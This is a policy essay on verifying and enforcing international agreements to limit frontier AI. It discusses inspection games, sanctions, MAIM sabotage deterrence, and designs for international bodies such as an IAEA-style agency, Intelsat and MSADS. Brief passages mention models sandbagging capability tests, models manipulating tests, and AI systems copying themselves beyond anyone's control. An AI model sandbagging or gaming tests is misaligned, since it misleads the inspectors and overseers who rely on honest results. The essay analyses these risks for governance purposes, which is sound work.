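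Research done by AI at least leaves records. An approved model runs on the same servers whether it is designing a better training method or summarising contracts, and a network tap would record both. Rerunning the job would confirm that the company had correctly declared the model and its output, but someone would still have to decide whether the request was forbidden AI research or ordinary programming, which can look very similar.

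Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. Cankaya proposes keeping the records and having AI inspectors search them again as their software improves, since a cheater cannot know what future software will be able to detect. This could deter a government that fears exposure years later, but it would help little if the cheating had already produced a lasting lead.

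Rules about which model a company may run are easier to check than rules about what it may use the model for. Amodo gives the example of proving that the model on a company's research servers is one that has passed certain tests. Amodei's proposed waiting period could be checked in this way, since inspectors would only have to confirm that the new model was absent from the research servers until the 60 or 90 days were over, without judging what any request was for. The previous model could still do research during that time, so the waiting period would slow self-improvement without ending it.

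Tests of a model's abilities can also mislead because a model may do worse on a test than it could, a problem known as sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list among the open challenges. Inspectors might then correctly confirm that a dangerous model got a low score. Even an accurate score shows only that the model complies with the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that whether the rule prevents the harm it was written for is a separate question.

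AI-enabled weapons may be even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification after five years of work, because the devices move around and armies will not want foreign inspectors reading their software.

### Seventeen years of Soviet cheating

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

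The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty and was one of its first members. Within about two years of signing, it began to expand its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible, and nobody could settle the matter without access to the site.

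In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described its scale. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Insiders and national intelligence, two of the sources of evidence that Baker and colleagues recommend, had eventually worked, but confirmation took about 17 years. In Gan's model of an AI pause, a cheater needs a year or less to overtake its rival.

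Large-scale AI training should be easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about as much electricity as 8,000 American homes, while equipment for growing anthrax can look like equipment for making vaccines. Work on new algorithms is more like the Soviet programme, because it needs expert staff but only ordinary buildings, and much of the knowledge has peaceful uses. Tens of thousands of people kept that programme largely secret for so long that a ban on AI research should not depend mainly on staff reporting violations.

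Governments spent the 1990s negotiating inspections for the biological treaty. The United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and would expose commercial and military secrets. Britain had already studied the problem of secrets for other weapons, Milton writes, holding mock inspections at its own sensitive sites in 1988 and 1990 to see whether it could prove compliance without revealing confidential information. Governments could run similar exercises in AI data centres now, before they agree on any treaty, to learn how often honest sites fail to prove their compliance.

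## What would deter a violator or a country that refuses to join?

When Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a huge illegal biological weapons programme, no penalty followed. Better inspections might have exposed the programme years earlier, but exposure deters a government only if it expects to lose something.

The simplest inspection game shows how much it has to lose. Suppose a country gains *g* if it breaks the rules and nobody notices. With probability *p*, inspectors catch it in time to deny it that gain, and it loses *F* instead. Cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pF on average and complying is worth 0, so cheating does not pay when

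p ≥ g / (g + F).

If F is 40, inspectors need to catch at least 20% of violations when g is 10, about 71% when g is 100, and about 96% when g is 1,000.

Deterrence requires a higher detection rate when the penalty comes too late to take the gain away. The cheater then keeps g even if caught, so deterrence requires p ≥ g / F. For a gain of 10, that means catching 25% of violations, and for a gain of 100, even certain detection is not enough. A government that expects superintelligence to let it dominate its rivals may also doubt that anyone could punish it once it had won, so a penalty has to come while the violator can still lose the race.

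### Penalties from mild to severe

| Penalty | Who could impose it | How soon it would hurt | How it could fail or escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Inspectors, intelligence agencies, journalists | Days | The accused denies everything, and proof may reveal a spy |
| Loss of shared benefits | Whoever supplies the AI services or money | Hours, for a model on the supplier's servers | A country with good models of its own may not care |
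| Trade measures | Large markets, such as the US, the EU and China | Months to years | The target finds other buyers or retaliates |
| Loss of chips and chipmaking tools | The US, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea | At once for new supplies | Existing chips keep working; smuggling; retaliation |
| Sabotage | States with strong cyber forces or agents in place | Hours, after long preparation | Developers recover, or the victim strikes back |
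| Force | A few military powers | Hours to days | War, possibly nuclear |

Exposure may be enough to deter cheating when there is little to gain from it. Emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 fell soon after scientists reported that they had been rising. But a government that thought it was about to win the AI race would probably put up with the embarrassment.

Cutting off a violator's chips looks more promising because so few countries control the supply, but it does little about the violation that triggered it. Suppose a violator starts with as much computing power as its rivals and gets no more chips, while their computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. It has 40% of their computing power after one year and 16% after two. In the meantime, it can finish any training run that takes a few months. The United States has also already imposed much of this penalty on China. Chip controls would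 deter China more if it could get them lifted by complying with an agreement.

Trade sanctions have a poor record. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 34% of 204 cases since 1914. Sanctions aimed at a modest change of policy succeeded about half the time. The rate was only 31% for those meant to weaken the target's military power, which is closer to what an AI agreement would demand. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He concluded that force or the threat of it had decided the outcome in 18 of the others.

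These figures probably understate how well threats of sanctions work. A government that drops a plan because it fears sanctions seldom appears in the data, so researchers mostly count governments that had already decided to go ahead despite the threat. This is a reason to set penalties in advance, so that a potential violator can consider them before acting. But even successful sanctions usually take longer to work than a cheater in Gan's model needs to overtake a paused rival, which is a year or less.

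### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that great powers would sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded rather than wait for a treaty. They reasoned that a country that alone had superintelligence could build weapons nobody else could match, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They called this threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

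Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it is complete. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that MAIM can therefore work even if the victim never learns who did the damage. They think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most developers have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

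They do not expect the threat alone to keep the peace. They also want governments to discuss which activities they would attack, agree on escalation ladders that start with small disruptions, and open their projects to inspection. Governments would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid hardening them in ways that a rival could see as a bid for dominance.

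Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the prediction that states will behave like this from the recommendation that they should. He breaks the prediction into three steps, with China as the attacker:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- If so, China launches attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
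- If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. These figures are one researcher's judgments, and the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. The mildest attacks Delaney considers include hacking a training run and hiring American criminals to cut cables. The most severe is a nuclear explosion high above the United States that would destroy electronics across much of the country.

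The first step is disputed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether either country could get a decisive lead when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one if its AI systems did all its AI research.

**When to attack.** Of the triggers for an attack that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, fully automated AI research is the clearest. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that companies will reach it gradually, with each model doing a little more of the work, so no single step will seem to justify an attack. Once a country has plainly reached it, rivals may have little time left to act, though Hendrycks and Khoja expect months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that vague threats can deter. American generals have never said exactly how destructive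 a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

The comparison is less helpful than it seems, because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas research becomes automated a little at a time. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks American and Chinese officials expect a gradual contest with no sudden moment of defeat. If he is right, they mostly do not yet feel the fear that is supposed to drive MAIM.

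Governments that watch chips and data centres may still misjudge how far a rival's AI has advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which owed much to better algorithms and surprised senior American officials. The United States could also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence. A country that expects its rival to make such a mistake has a reason to strike first.

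False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country that may be attacked anyway gains less by complying. In the inspection game with a gain of 100 and a penalty of 40, if an innocent country has a 50% chance of suffering the penalty, the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 71% to 86%.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would endanger any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM would give rivals a reason to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular because a state would need good information to make a believable threat, but would get that information only after the threat had worked. A policy of attacking advanced projects also gives each side another reason to hide them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation, but predicts that deterrence will be temporary because better hardware and algorithms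 will keep changing what a state has to watch.

Sabotage may not do enough damage to deter a country. Developers can restart a damaged training run from the last saved copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In war games MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed but did not stop them. A country could also disperse its chips or move them underground. Mazarr doubts that either power could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

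*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) points out that, even if every attack succeeds, a country whose project is destroyed loses only about as much as one that stops its own. In the inspection game, *F* then covers little more than the wasted effort. With a gain of 100 and an *F* of 5, the rival has to stop at least 95% of attempts to deter the country from trying. Threatening to destroy other things the country values would raise *F* but would also make a wider war more likely.

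Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even against a country that races anyway. Defending against it uses up money and staff, threats against the riskiest methods may steer developers towards safer ones, and a country that rejects every demand for openness reveals its intentions. These are good reasons to think sabotage could slow a project, but they don't show that fear of sabotage would prevent one.

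**Escalation.** Mazarr's main objection is that MAIM reverses what kept the superpowers from going to war during the Cold War. Neither gained by striking first because the other could still retaliate, but under MAIM a state has to strike first to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, whereas China has several hundred.

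Sabotage could be both likely and harmful. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a game between the United States and China and finds that both would grow fastest by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding the possibility of a pre-emptive strike to the game makes it even less stable.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to become able to withstand any outcome of the AI race. They say their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of AI. It could reduce the temptation to start a war, but it would leave competitors as free to race as before, and dispersed, protected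 data centres would be harder for a treaty's inspectors to find.

MIRI instead wants to move the line earlier, to advanced chip factories and large concentrations of chips. Outsiders can see these more easily, and there would be more time to respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that countries could lengthen this warning time by reducing their AI infrastructure. But governments would struggle to make believable threats of serious action over chips that are not yet endangering anyone.

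### Making it worth more to comply

Rewards for complying can partly replace penalties. Suppose again that cheating gains 100 and the penalty is 40. The parties now also give each member benefits worth 30 for complying, and a member forfeits them if inspectors catch it cheating. Its total loss rises to 70, and the detection rate needed to deter cheating falls from 71% to 59%.

Some rewards also reduce the gain from cheating. If they include medicines or AI services that a country had hoped to get by racing, its extra gain from cheating might fall from 100 to 70. The necessary rate is then 50%. Without any rewards, the penalty would have to rise from 40 to 100 to give the same rate.

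Access to AI models is the quickest of these benefits to provide or withdraw, as long as the supplier keeps the models on its own servers. Guaranteed access could be very valuable to most countries, though they would want protection against losing it in an unrelated dispute. China has good models of its own and would probably care more about chips, which would also help it in an AI race. The parties could restrict new chips to monitored data centres, but a government that later left the agreement might seize the chips.

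The history of nuclear technology suggests that sharing AI could spread dangerous capabilities. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann later found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. A country given access to an AI model could use it for cyberattacks, or train its own model on the outputs. Sharing a medicine that AI helped design carries much less of this risk than giving access to the model. Giving access carries less risk than handing over the model weights, which the provider cannot take back.

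The most valuable reward for a great power might be an assurance that its rival will not use AI to overthrow it. A government that races partly out of fear would then have less reason to race. Delaney doubts that such a promise could bind a country after it had gained overwhelming power, because other states could no longer pressure it. He says the United States could train its models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and block any attempt to build a model without that safeguard, but he thinks it may be unwilling to accept such a tight constraint. China would also have to believe that no model without the safeguard existed.

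Governments have reason to doubt each other's promises of this kind. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory after Russia, Britain and the United States promised in 1994 to respect its borders, and Russia invaded it twenty years later. In 2018 the United States left its nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. A reward delivered in stages, as each side complies, relies less on promises about the distant future.

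### Would anyone punish a great power?

The trade conflict of 2025 suggests that penalties against a great power can be hard to sustain. The United States and China raised tariffs on each other above 100%, and China began restricting exports of rare-earth metals that foreign carmakers needed. Both soon cut the tariffs. That autumn, China announced much wider restrictions on minerals. In a later deal, China suspended these for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. The United States had suspended a technology control to settle a trade dispute, and it could do the same with a penalty for breaking an AI agreement.

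The same conflict shows that each country can hurt the other quickly, and an agreement between them could use that ability as a deterrent. But neither has tested whether such pressure would make the other give up something it considered vital.

A broader coalition might be harder to divide. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) proposes the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as a model for governing AI. This group of governments sets standards against money laundering, sends experts to assess countries and publishes lists of those that fall short. Wagman, who chaired its risk group, thinks finance is a better comparison than nuclear weapons because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. In her scheme, complying would bring market access and cooperation, while refusing would bring consequences that grow over time. She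 considers an understanding between the United States and China essential, but wants a coalition such as the G20 to support it.

FATF can put pressure on countries that need foreign capital. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that a place on its "grey list" reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. It has had less effect on money laundering itself, and a 2011 UN study estimated that authorities seized well under 1% of laundered money. Governments can tolerate a lot of undetected money laundering more easily than even one undetected AI project, which might be enough to defeat an agreement.

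Russia's case shows how much FATF's power over a country depends on that country's position. In 2000 FATF put Russia on its first blacklist. Russia passed a law against money laundering, came off the list two years later and joined the group in 2003. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended its membership in 2023 but did not return it to the blacklist, despite Ukraine's repeated requests. Blacklisting had worked when Russia was weaker and wanted to join the world's financial system. By 2023 Russia was at war and already under heavy sanctions, and several large FATF members still wanted to trade with it.

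### Wagman's pact without trust

In September, Wagman (2026) applied this experience to the United States and China in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. She does not expect them to agree on surveillance, censorship or military AI, or to believe each other's promises. She thinks they could still agree on avoiding a few catastrophes that neither wants, such as an AI system that copies itself beyond anyone's control or helps someone make a biological weapon.

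They would then choose early warning signs and specify in advance which development steps to slow or stop if those signs show danger growing faster than safeguards. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does unaided, more skilful attempts by models to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in the use of chips. Since no inspection would be perfect, the aim is to make cheating "sufficiently detectable, and sufficiently costly" that complying is the better choice, which is the condition of the inspection game in words.

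A brake may be easier to negotiate than a permanent speed limit, because neither side has to slow down on the day it signs. It also avoids the vagueness of MAIM's trigger, provided the two governments can agree on numbers, which will be difficult for some of her signs. An outsider may notice a jump in chip use, but measuring how much research AI is doing requires access inside the company. That amount is already rising fast, so a low threshold would stop work almost at once, and a high one might be reached too late.

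If either government caught the other cheating, it could penalize the cheater without a coalition by lifting its own limits on development. The cheater would still have whatever lead it had gained in secret, so the warning signs have to come early enough for the other country to notice the violation and catch up before either reaches the capability they both fear.

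## What kind of body could run a worldwide agreement?

Wagman's brake needs somebody to read the warning signs, announce that AI development has crossed a danger line, and tell the United States and China to slow down. Neither country would let the other do this alone, so most proposals give the job to an international body. The proposals differ on whether that body should inspect other people's work, build AI itself, or only advise.

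*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies: a commission that establishes what experts agree on, an organisation that sets standards and perhaps checks compliance, a partnership that spreads access to AI, and a laboratory for safety research. These and other proposals mostly copy existing organisations.

| Model | What it does | Who decides | Who pays | Speed |
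|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (inspectorate) | Checks that civilian nuclear material stays out of weapons | A board of 35 countries, mostly by simple majority | Members, with rich countries paying more | Founded 1957; standard inspection agreement in the early 1970s |
| CERN (joint laboratory) | Runs particle accelerators near Geneva | One vote per member country | Members, according to national income | Founded 1954; first accelerator 1957 |
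| Intelsat (shared enterprise) | Built and ran communications satellites | Members, with votes weighted by use | Members, as investors and customers | Founded 1964; first satellite 1965 |
| Financial Action Task Force (club) | Sets standards against money laundering | Members, by consensus | Members | Founded 1989; first standards 1990 |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (scientific panel) | Summarises climate research | Governments approve each summary line by line | Governments, voluntarily | Five to seven years per full assessment |

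A scientific panel is the easiest of these to set up, because it cannot give anyone orders. The UN General Assembly created one for AI in August 2025, with 40 members. Such a panel could help narrow down where the danger lies, which determined success or failure in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. But it would have much less research to work with than climate panels do. Ho and colleagues note that one recent climate assessment drew on 14,000 papers, and they suggest that less formal panels may suit AI's pace better.

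CERN exists because particle accelerators became too expensive for any one European country. The cost of frontier AI is rising in a similar way, but rivals have more reason to keep AI research secret. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that rivals can share a physics laboratory because its results have little military use. He considers a joint American and Chinese AI project neither feasible nor desirable. A laboratory that worked only on safety would be less sensitive, but it would need access to AI companies' best models and would take safety researchers away from those companies.

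### The plan to own the atom

In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, an American panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would have a worldwide monopoly on the main steps towards a bomb and would run the mines and plants itself. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the planners thought that a body that only policed others would not know enough to recognise new threats. International ownership would also make violations easier to define, because any country running its own plant would be in breach, whatever it said the plant was for.

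Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN, added "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and discussing how to check compliance afterward. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the United States refused to give up its bombs before controls were working because it feared Soviet troops in Europe, while the Soviet Union would not give up its veto and was building a bomb of its own. A UN commission approved the plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council in June 1948, State Department records show, and tested its first bomb the next year.

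Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure of the 1946 negotiations on nuclear weapons "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were necessary to produce it. They also list reasons AI would be harder to control. More nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate against any attack, whereas nobody can see a point at which more AI would stop being useful. The 1946 negotiators had also just seen nuclear weapons destroy two cities. But a radical plan became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, so a lack of political interest today is weak evidence about what governments would consider after a disaster.

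### From the inspectors to the Security Council

The arrangement that did emerge was a bargain. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that already had the bomb promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which handles a suspected breach in four steps:

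1. Inspectors find something that doesn't match a country's declarations and ask for an explanation.
2. If the answer doesn't satisfy them, the agency's director reports to its board.
3. The board can demand more access. If it finds a breach, it reports the country to the UN Security Council.
4. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, if nine of its 15 members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes it.

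Iraq's case shows how the first step can fail. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the declared nuclear material at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme in other buildings there. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. It did not approve stronger inspection rules until 1997, and countries may decline them. By 2003 the inspectors were harder to deceive, but governments could still ignore their findings. That March they reported finding no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and the United States and its allies invaded within two weeks.

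In North Korea, the inspectors did their job, but the Council failed to enforce the treaty. In 1992, chemical traces suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to let inspectors see two more sites, and the board reported the country to the Council in April 1993. The Council asked it to comply. A deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production for eight years, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, 13 years after the board's first report.

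The overall record is better than these two cases suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Inspections are part of the reason, and so are American promises to defend allies that might otherwise have built their own weapons. But the agency mostly watches countries without the bomb on behalf of countries with it, and an AI agreement would have to restrain the strongest powers. If the Security Council enforced the agreement, the United States and China could each veto their own punishment.

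### Inspection backed by chips

Belfield tries to avoid the Security Council by linking four institutions. Governments would first regulate their own developers. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check whether countries followed them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. The United States and its allies could combine their largest training runs in one project. He compares this project to the F-35 fighter jet, because allies shared the jet's cost and got access according to what they paid.

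The link between inspection and supply comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets members export nuclear material to other countries only under the agency's safeguards. Belfield argues that the link would be stronger for chips. Each sensitive nuclear product has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A country also cannot rely on a stockpile of chips for long, because they become outdated. Punishing a violator would not require a vote, because the suppliers would stop selling to it.

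The main gap is China, since Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies only, partly because of mistrust over espionage and export controls. Such an agency could stop a smaller country from becoming a haven for careless developers, but it would not cover the rivalry between the United States and China that makes an agreement necessary. Countries such as Saudi Arabia might also resent a system in which chipmakers decide who may buy chips. Belfield judges the joint project better than private and national projects on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, but ranks it last on feasibility. He also warns that the scheme becomes less useful if better algorithms or distributed training reduce the need for large clusters.

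### A shared enterprise

Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes accept partners. In the early 1960s the United States could have built a global satellite network alone. It chose a joint one because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts. (Forethought is a research organisation, and AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any economically useful mental work.)

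The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules kept its share above 50.5%. Important decisions needed another 12.5% on top of the American vote, so some European countries had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days on certain matters, such as budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. Europe could therefore delay a launch but not block it. The founders got the organisation running quickly by signing a temporary agreement and promising to renegotiate. The renegotiated terms capped the American vote at 40%.

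In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill adapts this design. Nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would fund a joint project and hire companies to do the work. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless it approved them. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that followed the rules 10%. The project would sell the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

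The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal omits the requirement for the founders' consent to amendments and requires only two-thirds of the votes. It also lets companies buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only countries' votes, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The United States could then change the treaty by itself, though drafters could easily fix this.

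One larger problem is that the project would speed up AI now in return for control later. It would do training runs 3 or even 10 times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could pause. The other problem is that China could join only as a minor shareholder, so it might build a rival instead. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched a rival network that never grew large, but a rival AI project could be dangerous even if it were much smaller than the main one. Intelsat is also weak evidence on whether a country with superintelligence would keep a promise to renegotiate its own share downwards.

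### Letting states act when the body does not

A 2026 proposal, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), is meant to work even if the central body fails or turns against its members. It combines a strong international organisation with the threat of sabotage from Hendrycks's deterrence plan. The organisation would gather most of the world's frontier compute into a few remote, closely monitored sites and develop AI there for all members. It would punish violators by cutting off their access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute. Each step would need more votes than the one before.

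Member states would keep powers independent of the organisation. A minority of perhaps 30% could switch off chips anywhere in the system, and states could vote for a pause even if the organisation opposed it. In an extreme case, a single state could bomb a site, which is why the sites would be far from cities.

The argument that this would be more stable than inspections alone is that countries with equally good AI would still race, because each could get ahead by handing more of its economy and army to AI than its rivals dare to. If all the compute is in shared sites and inspectors can see what members use it for, that advantage mostly disappears. A secret project would have far less compute than the shared one. No great power could protect a violator with a veto, and states could still act if somebody took over the organisation itself.

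The weakest part of the proposal is enforcement by bombing. A site in Nevada would still be American territory, and other countries' formal right to attack it would not determine how the President responded. Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 is a discouraging precedent. It came the day after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel did not wait for the Security Council. Iran, unlike the United States, could not respond with nuclear weapons.

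The organisation's exclusive rights would also cover more AI research over time. They would apply above a compute threshold, which would fall as algorithms improved. Within several years, they might extend to research on clusters that a university could afford.

The proposal's model for moving quickly is the European Coal and Steel Community, which went from a French minister's speech in May 1950 to a working authority in August 1952. But West Germany had a special reason to agree, because joining ended the controls that the victors of the war had placed on its coal and steel in the Ruhr. The United States, by contrast, would be giving up a lead that nobody else controls, so the plan relies on countries such as France to press it into joining. They would do this by announcing in advance what they might do to AI projects outside the system. The plan's author is unsure whether this would do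 more good than harm.

### Many bodies instead of one

All these designs put one organisation at the centre. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying people who managed without one. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, about a hundred of whom were fighting over the best spots by around 1970. After a decade of trial and error, they settled on a system. Each September they listed everyone entitled to fish and every good location, spaced so that nets would not block each other, and drew lots for the locations. Each boat then moved one place east every day until January, and one place west every day after that, which gave everyone the same chance at the passing fish.

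The system needed no inspectors. A fisher who took someone else's spot would meet its owner there that morning, and the other fishers would support the owner because they wanted their own turns. Ostrom still classed the arrangement as fragile.

She drew on many such cases to identify eight features of groups that lasted. They know who may use the resource. Their rules fit local conditions, and the users help to change them. People accountable to the users watch for cheating. Penalties start small and rise for repeat offenders. Members can settle disputes cheaply, and the government lets the group organise itself. Small groups form part of bigger ones when the resource is large.

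Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of community resource management in 2010 and found the principles well supported, though critics thought the list incomplete. Most of the evidence comes from communities that share a forest, a fishery or an irrigation canal. In 2011, Paul Stern concluded that much of the list also applied, with some changes, to global resources and risky new technologies.

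For an AI agreement between great powers, the most useful of the eight is monitoring by people with a stake in the result. American inspectors in Chinese data centres would have the same motive as the fisher whose turn it is. Small first penalties also make sense, because the checks could produce many false alarms. Two or three powers should find it easier to agree on rules than a hundred fishers did.

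The comparison is limited because a country could gain far more by cheating than a fisher could. A fisher who takes someone else's spot gets one day's catch and has to face his neighbours the next morning, whereas a country that cheats its way to a lead in AI may never have to answer to the others. The fishers also had the Turkish state to deal with violence. Ostrom's principles therefore suit the parts of an agreement where cheating gains little, such as reporting incidents or sharing safety tests. They give much less reason to think that countries would honour a halt.

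In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose another way to divide the work. A government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check their results instead of writing technical rules itself. A regulator licensed in several countries could use the same methods in all of them, which might spread good practice faster than a treaty would.

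Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid the rating agencies that judged their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on governments to withdraw the licences of bad regulators. That can work for car accidents, which happen often enough to measure a regulator's record, but nobody can measure its record on catastrophes that have not happened yet.

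Several overlapping bodies could also catch each other's mistakes. But countries, like the banks, would be tempted to take their business to whichever body required the least. An agreement could reduce that temptation by applying the strictest finding, so that a model would have to satisfy every body with authority over it.

### Changing the limits in time

A body that sets a compute limit has to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. The table takes the rate of improvement that MIRI cites, threefold per year, and applies it to the ways existing treaties change their rules.

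| How a change takes effect | Precedent | Usual minimum delay | How much weaker an AI limit would get meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of members vote, and the result binds all | Ozone treaty, for chemicals already on its list | 6 months | 1.7 times |
| The council recommends it and no member objects | Chemical Weapons Convention, for technical annexes | 9 months | 2.3 times |
| It takes effect unless a third of members object | Ship safety rules | 18 months | 5 times |
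| Governments ratify it one by one | Ozone treaty's 2016 amendment | 27 months | 12 times |

Shipping shows that an agreement is easier to update when silence counts as consent. Amendments to a 1960 safety convention took effect only if two-thirds of the member countries actively accepted them. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none came into force. The 1974 convention counted silence as consent, and its amendments have regularly taken effect on a date fixed in advance.

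An AI treaty could go further and lower its limit automatically, by a formula, unless members voted to stop it. Countries that wanted a looser limit would then have to win a vote. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely, so the formula could be wrong, and a technical body would have to correct it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement assigns threshold updates to its technical body. The EU's AI Act has a weaker version, which lets officials update its compute threshold but, Ansari notes, sets no automatic formula.

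### Who may order a halt

If an AI system escaped, there would not be six months to hold a vote. If fewer countries have to approve a halt, it can come faster, but countries will also order one more often by mistake or to hurt a rival. Suppose each member has a 5% chance in any year of wrongly wanting a halt and a 60% chance of wanting one in a real emergency, and that members decide independently.

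| Who must agree | Chance of a needless halt in a year | Chance of a halt in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of nine members | 37% | Almost 100% |
| Any three of nine | 0.8% | 97% |
| Any six of nine | About one in a million | 48% |
| Nine of 15, including five with vetoes | Close to zero | 7% |

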